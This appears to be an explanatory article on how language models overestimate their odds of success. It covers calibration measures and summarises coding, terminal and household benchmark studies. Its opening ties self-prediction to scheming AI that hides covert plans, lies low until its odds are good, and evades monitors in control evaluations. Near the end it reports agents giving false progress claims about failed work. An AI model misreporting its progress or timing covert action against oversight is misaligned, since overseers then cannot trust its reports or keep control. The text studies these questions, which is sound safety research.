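# Overconfidence of language models about their own abilities and odds of success

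## What it means to judge one's own odds of success

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write text from huge collections of existing text. Developers increasingly use them to build agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a browser. Before an agent begins a task, a user can ask it how likely it is to succeed. Its answer is a success estimate, the probability a model gives that it will complete a task. Many tasks have an outcome that anyone can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, so researchers can collect hundreds of success estimates and compare them with the results.

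Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that a long task uses up time and money even when it fails, so a good agent has to know when not to start one.

Safety researchers have a further reason to study how models judge their odds. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, a definition close to the one in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents. Developers who noticed such aims would probably retrain the model or shut it down, which gives the model grounds for hiding some of what it does. A covert plan is a course of action a misaligned model would hide from its developers because they would stop it. A model with such a plan can lie low, behaving as wanted for now because an attempt would probably fail or be caught. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case the "treacherous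 turn". As the reference entry *Treacherous Turn* summarises it, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once it is too strong to stop. *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines a version closer to present-day training, in which a model performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later.

A misaligned model can lie low until its odds are good only if it can tell what those odds are. How well it could choose its moment therefore depends partly on a skill that people can measure on ordinary work. Whether it wants to act is a separate matter. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, distinguishes the propensity to scheme from the capability. Judging one's odds is part of the capability. Most of the measurements come from programming and other checkable tasks, so extending them to covert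 plans is an inference that needs its own argument.

### Ten tasks, two models

Suppose two models attempt the same ten programming tasks, estimate their chance of success before each one, and succeed at the same four. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Model A's estimate | Model B's estimate | Outcome for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | success |
| 2 | 95% | 30% | success |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | success |
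| 4 | 85% | 50% | failure |
| 5 | 80% | 30% | success |
| 6 | 75% | 50% | failure |
| 7 | 75% | 30% | failure |
| 8 | 70% | 30% | failure |
| 9 | 70% | 50% | failure |
| 10 | 65% | 30% | failure |

The overconfidence gap is the average success estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. Model A's estimates average 80% and it succeeded 40% of the time, so its gap is 40 points. Model B also succeeded 40% of the time, but its estimates average 40%, so its gap is zero.

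A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its actual success rates at each level of confidence, not just on average. For example, it should succeed at about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. Model A gave 70% or 75% to four tasks and failed all of them. Model B isn't perfectly calibrated either. It gave 50% to five tasks and 30% to the other five, and succeeded at two in each group. Its estimates were therefore ten points too high for the first group and ten points too low for the second, and these errors cancel in the average.

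The expected calibration error (ECE) keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out. It groups tasks with similar estimates, takes the absolute difference between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its number of tasks. For Model B, the difference is 10 points in both groups, so the ECE is 0.10. For Model A, grouping the estimates by tens gives differences of 6.7 points in the nineties (three tasks, all successes), 32.5 in the eighties, 72.5 in the seventies and 65 for the single task in the sixties. The weighted average is 44 points, so the ECE is 0.44.

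ECE depends on how the estimates are grouped. If all ten of Model B's estimates go into one group, its ECE drops to zero. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions in each, while other researchers divide the scale into groups of equal width. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that such choices can change which method scores best.

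Discrimination, which the discussion above doesn't cover, is a model's ability to give higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail, whatever its average estimate. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random success got a higher estimate than a random failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. Model A gives the success a higher estimate in every pair except one, where it gave task 4 more than task 5, so its AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96. Model B gets 6 pairs right, 6 wrong and ties on 12, so its AUROC is 0.5.

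Model A is more useful than Model B for most purposes, even though it is badly overconfident and Model B's average estimate is right. Model A's estimates separate its successes from its failures almost perfectly, and subtracting 40 points from each one eliminates the overconfidence gap while leaving the AUROC at 0.96. No such correction can help Model B, because it gave the same estimate to tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Correcting Model A does require a record of past outcomes on similar tasks to determine how much to subtract.

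Psychologists who study metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking) make the same distinction. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models and call discrimination "sensitivity".

### One score for both

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. On task 4, Model A's estimate was 0.85 and it failed, which adds 0.85² = 0.72. On task 1, its estimate was 0.95 and it succeeded, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025. Over the ten tasks, Model A scores 0.33 and Model B scores 0.25, so Model B does better even though its estimates don't separate the tasks it completes from the ones it fails. After the 40-point correction, Model A scores 0.17.

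A standard piece of algebra, which Lin and colleagues trace to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, explains the reversal. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − sorting power + base-rate uncertainty

The last part depends only on how often the model succeeds. With a 40% success rate, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Model B has a calibration error of 0.01 and no sorting power, which gives 0.01 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.25. A forecaster who answered "40%" to everything would do slightly better, at 0.24, and would have an ECE of exactly zero, even though none of the individual forecasts would be informative. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) warn against reporting ECE alone because a low value can come from estimates that cluster around the average.

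The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. If the true chance of success is *q* and the model states *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² otherwise. The expected penalty is therefore (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can get an ECE of zero by stating its average success rate every time.

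### Before, during and after the attempt

A model has different evidence at different points in a task, so interpreting its estimate requires knowing when the estimate was made. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages for a coding agent. Before the attempt, the estimating agent sees a description of the fault and may read the existing code, but may not change or run anything. During the attempt, it sees the work so far and gives an estimate a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Afterwards, it sees the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and estimates whether it solves the problem.

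A model's estimate of its own success informs different decisions depending on when it is made. An early estimate helps decide whether to commit resources at all, one made midway helps decide whether to stop or call a person, and a late one helps decide whether to accept the result. Early research focused mostly on late estimates. *Confidence Before Answering*, a 2026 paper, classifies much of the earlier work as "answer-first" methods, in which the model's confidence is extracted only after it answers.

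For a covert plan, the early estimate matters most. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed action can lead to detection. An accurate judgment after the attempt does not help an attacker whom the defenders have already noticed. An estimate made halfway might still help if the earlier steps left no trace.

It is hard to get a model's estimate before it attempts the task, because many current models reason at length, out of the user's sight, before they reply. A model asked how likely it is to solve a short puzzle may solve the puzzle first, and its estimate is then an assessment of finished work rather than a forecast. Barkan and colleagues therefore turned off hidden reasoning for short coding tasks. Tasks that need many tool calls mostly avoid this problem, because a model can't complete them through reasoning alone.

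### Knowing an answer and finishing a job

For question answering, Kadavath and colleagues defined two quantities that later researchers adopted. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability it assigns, before any answer is proposed, to answering a question correctly. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on another. The correct value of P(IK) is the share of right answers over many tries. If 20 of 30 sampled answers are right, it is two thirds.

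In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make precise the difference between judging a single answer and judging a model's capability. Suppose a model gets a question right seven times in ten. A perfect judge of one given answer would say 1 or 0, since that answer is either right or wrong, while a perfect judge of the model's capability would say 0.7. When scored against single answers, this correct estimate of 0.7 still has an average Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the *q*(1 − *q*) term again. Yang and colleagues remove this term by comparing the estimate with the model's long-run accuracy on the question instead of with one answer.

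P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, can mislead in two ways. A model might give low values to hard questions merely because they look hard to anybody, which would reflect knowledge about the questions and not about itself. Kadavath and colleagues raise this concern about their own method. A model can also answer correctly by luck, without knowing the answer. If asked for a composite number (one with divisors other than itself and 1) between 1 and 100, it would be right about three times in four by guessing at random.

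Kaddour and colleagues extend the idea from answers to whole courses of action. They define P(IS), "probability that I succeed", as the probability that an agent built on a given model completes a task, given the information available at the time of asking. They contrast knowing the capital of France with fixing a bug through a series of file edits, commands and test runs. The "I" refers somewhat loosely to the model rather than a particular run, since one run does the work and a separate run of the same model judges it.

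P(IS) is harder to estimate than P(IK), partly because small chances of error compound over many steps. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, given that all the earlier ones went right, and it can't repair mistakes, then it completes 50 steps with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A model could be excellent at judging single steps and still be far off about the whole task. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes will do better than this, so a good estimate also has to account for how well the agent recovers.

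An agent also can't reliably calculate its odds of finishing a task by multiplying its confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent with two steps, each with a 50% chance of working. If the agent states 50% for both, it is perfectly calibrated on each step, and multiplying gives 25%. But if both steps work only when the same coin lands heads, the true chance of finishing is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other needs tails, it is zero. The step estimates are identical in both cases because they don't include how the steps depend on each other.

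A model's odds of success also depend on facts outside the model. A web page may be out of date, a tool may return an error, and a colleague may or may not read the log file. A model can't predict these from accurate self-knowledge alone. A covert plan would depend heavily on such facts, including whether anyone is watching.

### Where the estimate comes from

The simplest way to get a model's estimate of its odds is to ask for a percentage. This works on any model that produces text and takes little extra computation, and an agent can attach a number to every action it takes. Some researchers also infer confidence from the model's wording. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), for example, maps hedging phrases to probabilities and compares them with stated percentages. With either approach, as Lin and colleagues note, the stated confidence is itself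 model output, and it may match the success rate on average without reflecting the model's internal state in a particular case. A misaligned model might also have reasons to misstate its odds.

A second source of confidence estimates is the probability a model computes, at each point in a text, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. To measure P(True), researchers show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of "True". Both methods require access to the token probabilities and work best when the reply is a single token, because in free text the probability is split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and every other way of giving the same answer.

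Researchers can also ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. If eight replies in ten match, the confidence is 80%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups replies by meaning before measuring the spread. A model can still be consistently wrong. The method is harder to use with agents, because repeating a long task ten times takes a lot of computation and it isn't obvious when two attempts count as the same. Lin and colleagues mention database queries that differ in wording but return identical results, and identical tool calls that return different results because something changed in between.

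The last common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a model will succeed from its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply. Kadavath and colleagues did something similar for P(IK), adding an extra output to the model and training the two together on questions with known results. A probe can make a true forecast because it can read the model's state at the end of the question, before the answer begins. This method requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled outcomes. Researchers also need to check that the probe isn't just picking up on the wording of the question, so Ghosh and colleagues run a plain word-counting classifier alongside it. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information can be extracted from the model, which may not use it itself.

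Researchers can also infer a model's confidence from its choices instead of asking for a number. Ghosh and colleagues include a test in which a model may answer or pass, gaining one point for a correct answer, losing two for a wrong one and scoring zero for a pass. Answering has a better expected score than passing only when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so each choice indicates whether the model's implied confidence is above or below that threshold. Experiments are needed to show whether such choices agree with the percentages a model states, and studies of agents mostly rely on the stated percentages.

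## Predicting success before starting a task

The simplest way to test whether a model can predict its own success is to show it a task and ask for its chance of completing it in one conversation, and have it do the task in a separate one. Barkan and colleagues did this with models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, using 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming exercises. Each problem describes a single function to write, and automatic tests check whether the code works.

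The researchers told the model not to solve the problem yet and to reply only with a percentage. They said it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing then would be "a very costly mistake". They did not include an explicit warning against overconfidence. Such a warning might have lowered the estimates without making them better informed. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning to keep the models from solving the problem first, and they consider this a significant limitation. People normally run models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on for hard tasks.

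The study has two more experiments. In one, the model is offered nine contracts in a row, each to solve a BigCodeBench problem, and estimates its chance of success before accepting or declining each one. It earns a dollar for a correct solution and loses a dollar for a wrong one. In the other, ten models fix bugs in real software and give a new estimate after every tool call, up to 70 calls.

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 make forecasts for much longer tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of bugs and feature requests from real software projects. On average, a solution changes 107 lines in four files. One agent attempted each task, which could take about 15 minutes, and a second agent built on the same model made the forecast. The forecaster could read the code and the project's history but could not start on a solution,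 because it might then judge its own unfinished work instead of the task.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) studied terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure a system, process data or train a model. It compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, which is about 80 times larger. The forecaster saw only the text of the task. The researchers averaged five forecasts per task and compared the average with the results of 32 attempts, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a single attempt.

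Repeated attempts can give a very different estimate of a model's odds of success than a single attempt. When Yang and colleagues had a small model answer trivia questions 100 times each, the questions it got wrong on one try had long-run success rates anywhere from zero to 100%.

### How far the forecasts overshoot

Every model in the three studies overestimated how often it would succeed. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro and OpenThoughts-TBLite, the easier of the two terminal benchmarks. A model's average forecast is its success rate plus its overconfidence gap. The last column is the Brier score the model would get if its forecast for every task were its overall success rate.

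| Model | Benchmark | Actual success | Average forecast | Gap (points) | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 35% | 70% | 35 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 27% | 64% | 37 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 22% | 99% | 77 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
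| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

None of the six models beats the constant forecast, although GLM-5.2 comes close. The models' estimates may still contain some information about which tasks are harder, but the error in their average level outweighs it.

GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were also overconfident across nearly the whole range of their estimates, not just on a few badly misjudged tasks. Kaddour and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to each model's overconfidence gap, 0.35 and 0.77 respectively. ECE ignores whether each group of estimates is too high or too low, so the two figures can match only if practically every group was too high, including the groups with low estimates.

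On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder terminal benchmark, the gaps were 15 points for GLM-5.2, 24 for Tmax-9B and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. These are only two or three points larger than on TBLite, even though actual success fell by about 10, 24 and 20 points. So the models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks by most of the right amount, based on the text alone, but their forecasts were too high on both benchmarks.

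These gaps depend on the tasks as well as the model. Benchmark designers want problems that current models often fail, and frontier models complete only 23% to 44% of SWE-bench Pro. A model that treated each task as a typical request from a programmer would overestimate its success on such a benchmark, even if its forecasts were reasonable for everyday work. This probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of 99%, which would be too high for almost any collection of substantial programming jobs.

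### Which tasks will succeed

Before starting, most models can distinguish tasks they will solve from tasks they will fail only somewhat better than chance. Barkan and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.5, the level of chance, for most of the models they tested on BigCodeBench, but only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. On SWE-bench Pro, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro.

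The SWE-bench Pro figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the data fit anything from guessing to a fairly useful ability to sort tasks by likely success. Each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 of 100 tasks, which is too few for a more precise estimate. Gemini 3 Pro's figure is low because the model put its chance of success at 99% on nearly every task, and identical estimates can't rank one task above another.

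Consulting several models doesn't help much if they are all too optimistic. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

People may not be any better at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cash and others in which models distinguished their correct answers from their incorrect ones about as well as people did, or better, on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The researchers in these three studies did not ask human programmers to predict their own results on the same coding tasks, which would be expensive for long tasks.

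### Separating the forecast from the answer

Exam questions allow a cleaner comparison between forecasting and judging a finished answer, because researchers can request the confidence estimate before or after the answer and change nothing else. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly. It then answers them in response to a separate prompt.

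Forecasting separately from answering substantially reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on expert questions. In expert physics, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.43 when it gave each answer and a confidence together, and 0.21 when it gave the forecast separately. Claude 3 Sonnet's fell from 0.56 to 0.17. The separate forecasts covered ten questions at a time, and this grouping alone could have caused the change, so the researchers also had the models answer ten questions and then estimate how many they had got right. The ECE was then 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Claude 3 Sonnet, which suggests that the separation was responsible.

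The method often worsened calibration on easy questions. Llama 3 70B got 90% of the college biology questions right, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.01 to 0.17 when it gave the forecast separately. Some of those forecasts must have been too low, because forecasting 100% on every question would have produced an ECE of only 0.10.

Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging confidence, so the model falls back on its usual high number. A simpler explanation fits much of the data about as well. Asking for confidence separately may just lower the numbers, which helps where they were too high and hurts where they weren't. Only GPT-4o's forecasts became clearly more sensitive to difficulty. The other two models' forecasts varied little, whatever their accuracy.

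The forecasts also became more confident when the researchers told a model to answer as an expert and less confident when they told it to answer as a layman, though its accuracy hardly changed.

Yang and colleagues asked three small models to estimate their probability of success before answering questions from seven collections, and compared the estimates with the models' accuracy over 100 attempts. The results varied widely. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.28 expected from picking probabilities at random. On the same competition, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.06, although it is a reasoning model and may have worked out some of the answers before stating its odds. The researchers used questions with known results to learn what success rate each of Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities corresponded to. Correcting the probabilities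 this way lowered its score to 0.13.

### Household tasks and the models of late 2026

The optimism persists in models from the second half of 2026 and extends beyond programming. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, controlled a simulated body in furnished rooms. The 100 tasks ranged from simple gestures to chores with several parts, such as washing one's face and then eating bread. Before acting, each model predicted which requirements of the task it would meet and gave the probability that this prediction was exactly right.

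The models generally expected near-complete success and lowered their predictions as they worked. Their confidence was still a fairly good guide to which predictions would come true. Before the attempt, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna, well above the SWE-bench Pro figures.

The household study mixes very easy tasks with harder ones, so this should not be read as a jump in self-knowledge between early and late 2026. A model can earn a high AUROC there by distinguishing simple tasks like waving a hand from chores with several parts, whereas SWE-bench Pro consists entirely of substantial jobs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that a score pooled over many tasks mixes real foresight with differences in difficulty. The household study also measures confidence that the prediction is correct, so a model that correctly predicted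 failure would count as right. That probably matters little, since the models mostly predicted success.

*EmbodiedMonitor* also tested how much of the error a simple correction could remove. It used some of the tasks to fit a curve that converted each model's stated confidence into a corrected one, then tested the curve on the other tasks. Calibration error fell for all eight models. The invented Model A, whose estimates are 40 points too high but in nearly the right order, is an extreme case of the same pattern.

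However, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments in which current models underestimated their general capability. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which summarises a model's overall ability. Their estimates barely changed even when they could search the web and run code to test themselves.

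This contradicts the coding results less directly than it seems to, because a model can rank itself too low among other models and still expect a particular bug to be easy to fix. But it makes "overconfident" a poor description of a model's whole view of itself, and it is a reason to measure forecasts on particular tasks instead of asking models how good they are.

### What a forecaster can go on

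Before a model attempts a task, the task's wording is often its only evidence of how likely it is to succeed. The wording can show how many things have to go right, whether the instructions are vague and whether the tools are obscure. The terminal results suggest that models use this evidence, because their forecasts of success fell as the tasks became harder.

However, the wording is the same for models with different abilities. On one terminal task that Suvarna and colleagues describe, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common either pattern is, but the first shows that a forecast can be reasonable for the task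 and still be far too high for the model that made it.

A model's forecast shows self-knowledge only if it contains information that an outsider couldn't get from reading the task. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied this standard to earlier experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did just as well, so the models' success wasn't evidence of special access to their own workings. The experiments concerned internal activity rather than the odds of fixing a bug, but the same comparison could be used to test coding forecasts.

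Reading the existing code gives a forecaster more evidence. One SWE-bench Pro task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was having to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying software, without being able to look it up. The attempt failed. This is about as good as such forecasts get, because the forecaster identified a specific fact that the task required and that it might not know.

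A model may also recognise a task as similar to ones in its training data, but it is doubtful how far this familiarity extends. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their accuracy on factual questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the models' real accuracy. In other subjects, they followed consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the rest. A model relying on this signal would be overconfident on questions where it would give the same wrong answer every time.

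A model predicting its own success mainly lacks a record of its past results. Developers train current models on huge numbers of tasks with known outcomes, yet Variengien suggests that models seem to retain no memory of how they did, and that descriptions of older models in their training text may shape how they assess themselves. A person who had attempted thousands of programming jobs would remember roughly how often they went well, but a model in a new conversation has no such record unless someone supplies one.

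A model may also not know which harness it will run in. A harness is the program that passes commands and results between a model and the computer. Suvarna and colleagues ran each model in several harnesses, and Qwen3.5-9B completed 43% of the TBLite tasks in one and 25% in another. The forecasting prompt didn't name a harness, so the model couldn't adjust its forecast for the difference.

Accidents also limit how well a model can predict success. In the household study, the researchers made doors fail to open and held objects drop, and about half of the attempts included at least one such disturbance. No model could know beforehand which attempts would be disturbed, but a well-calibrated one would have allowed for the possibility by lowering its estimate for every attempt.

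### What coding benchmarks leave out

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with an automated check of success that everyone accepts. Kaddour and colleagues point out that overconfidence may look different in tasks without such a check. People can disagree about whether an attempt to design an experiment or write an essay succeeded, and then it isn't clear what outcome the model was forecasting.

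Coding benchmarks also keep the agent's environment fixed. The code doesn't change while the agent reads it, and no colleague reviews the agent's edits or asks what they are for. An agent can fail 32 times and start afresh each time. Barkan and colleagues told models in the prompt that a failure would be costly, but failing had no real cost.

A covert plan would depend on things these benchmarks leave out, such as what the people watching would find suspicious and how they would respond. Barkan and colleagues propose measuring forecasts in control evaluations, tests in which a model tries to get harmful code past a monitor. Researchers could then compare the model's stated odds of evading the monitor with its actual success rate.

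## Revising the estimate during and after the work

Once an agent has started a task, it has new evidence from opening files, running commands and seeing which of them failed. If it can tell from this evidence how the work is going, its success estimates should fall on attempts that are heading for failure and rise on the others. Some models learn a little this way, but most stay too optimistic, and the error grows in some.

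### An estimate after every tool call

In their experiment with repeated estimates, Barkan and colleagues ran ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from real software projects. Five were Claude models and five were OpenAI models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. Each model gave an estimate after every tool call and a final one after submitting its work. The researchers told the models that a task might be impossible and that the test measured the accuracy of their estimates, not the number of bugs they fixed.

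Most models' estimates did not improve as they became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) discriminated significantly better between success and failure after submitting than after their first tool call. Reasoning models did about as well as the others, or worse. The researchers had expected them to do better because reasoning training might encourage a model to notice mistakes and change course.

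In the Sonnet models, discrimination first improved and then fell below its starting level. They gained confidence quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, and slowly on tasks they would fail. These invented estimates for six tasks show what that does to the AUROC:

| Point in the run | Three successes | Three failures | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60%, 70%, 80% | 55%, 65%, 75% | 67.5% | 0.67 |
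| Middle | 90%, 90%, 90% | 60%, 70%, 80% | 80% | 1 |
| End | 95%, 95%, 95% | 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0.5 |

The best time to ask a model like this for an estimate is partway through the run. At that point, every success has a higher estimate than every failure, so the AUROC is 1.0. By the end, the estimates for the failures have risen to match those for the successes. All six are equal, so the AUROC drops to 0.5. The overconfidence gap also grows, from 17.5 points to 45.

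An AUROC from the middle of a run is hard to interpret, however, because it can reflect timing as well as differences in difficulty between tasks. As *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* explains, a model's confidence may be higher on a success just because the run is nearly over. The paper tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which played a text-based game about household chores and stated its confidence at every step. Over whole runs, a rule based only on the step number, with lower scores for later steps, predicted success better than the model did, presumably because failed runs last longer. Barkan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing all tasks at the same step, carrying forward the last estimate of any run that has already finished.

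After its first few steps, the small model's confidence mostly reflected how hard the game was. Before any feedback, it gave 50% for all 64 games. Over the first three steps, its confidence separated easy games from hard ones well, with an AUROC of 0.83. It barely separated winning from losing attempts at the same game, with an AUROC of 0.61 on only 20 games. The SWE-bench Verified results can't show whether the larger models have the same weakness, because testing that would require several attempts at each task.

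### Doubts that don't track the outcome

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They had a second agent read the record of a run after a quarter, half and three quarters of its steps and estimate the chance of success. The table shows its average estimates and those of agents that saw only the task before the run or the finished patch after it.

| Model | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | Finished patch | Actual success |
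|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The agents became less confident as they worked, but no better at telling which runs would succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence gap shrank to 12 points by the last checkpoint, and Claude Opus 4.5 ended up ten points too pessimistic. But their estimates fell about equally on successes and failures, and the averages for the two groups stayed within about five points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the runs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC hardly moved from 0.53, and Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

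Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it succeeded on only 22 tasks, so the rise could easily be chance. For the other two models, anyone who stopped runs when the agent's confidence dropped would have been about as likely to stop a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The two studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Barkan and colleagues asked a model about its own work in the same conversation, where it could see its earlier estimates and might have tried to stay consistent with them. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that had done none of the work, and they prompted it to look for signs of confusion. They also used newer models and harder tasks.

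In the household study by Yang and colleagues, eight models judged their own runs and lowered their forecasts as they worked. This rules out the simplest explanation, that models always grow more confident when they judge their own work. But their estimates of how much they had completed got worse, and were 11 to 22 points too high late in the run. Early on, an estimate of zero is usually right. Later, the model has to check which requirements it has met and whether any are no longer met.

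Models also become more confident after steps that look like progress. From one report to the next, the models kept the same forecast 87.5% of the time, and about nine in ten of these unchanged forecasts were for complete success. All eight models became more confident in an unchanged forecast after reporting progress, even when they had made none, though real progress raised their confidence more.

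This would produce the pattern in the Sonnet models. Real progress would raise confidence quickly on tasks heading for success, and steps that merely looked productive would raise it slowly on the rest. An outside reader three quarters of the way through might instead mostly notice that the job is unfinished, and so lower its estimate on good and bad runs alike. Both explanations are guesses, since no one has checked them against the coding transcripts.

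### Mistaking activity for progress

The false progress reports in the household study were often basic errors. One model that had to wash its face and eat some bread ate an eggplant instead of the bread and reported progress with 96% confidence. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71% of GPT-6 Luna's false progress reports. In another run, a disturbance knocked the bread out of the model's hand. The model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, which was lying in plain view on the floor.

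*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers an explanation for such errors in office work. Its agent wrote code to do tasks in business software. A misspelled field name produced an error message immediately, but a decision that broke company policy produced none, so the agent could assume it had succeeded because its code ran. Training on programming may strengthen this habit, because the goal in programming is usually a script that runs and passes its tests. The household results fit this explanation. Models generally lowered their confidence after an explicit error message, but they often missed setbacks that didn't produce one. When a mop fell from its hand, DeepSeek's model reported with 99% confidence that nothing relevant had changed.

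Research projects give even less immediate feedback. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the data and code from five published machine-learning papers, with the papers' new methods removed, and asked them to beat the older methods. An agent built on GPT-5 did so in one of 15 runs.

In another run, the researchers described the missing method to the agent, which had to write a program that generates artificial training data. The program never generated any. The agent nevertheless wrote "Returns should improve substantially" when its scores were near zero, and later "Pipeline is in strong state" when it was averaging about 17 points, compared with 3,395 for the older method. It made both statements after changing code or launching a job, rather than after a test.

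Another agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, checked a training log at least six times over eight hours. The training had crashed, and the log had stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. The agent noticed that the log had stopped, but decided that the computer was probably buffering the output, since memory use had gone up.

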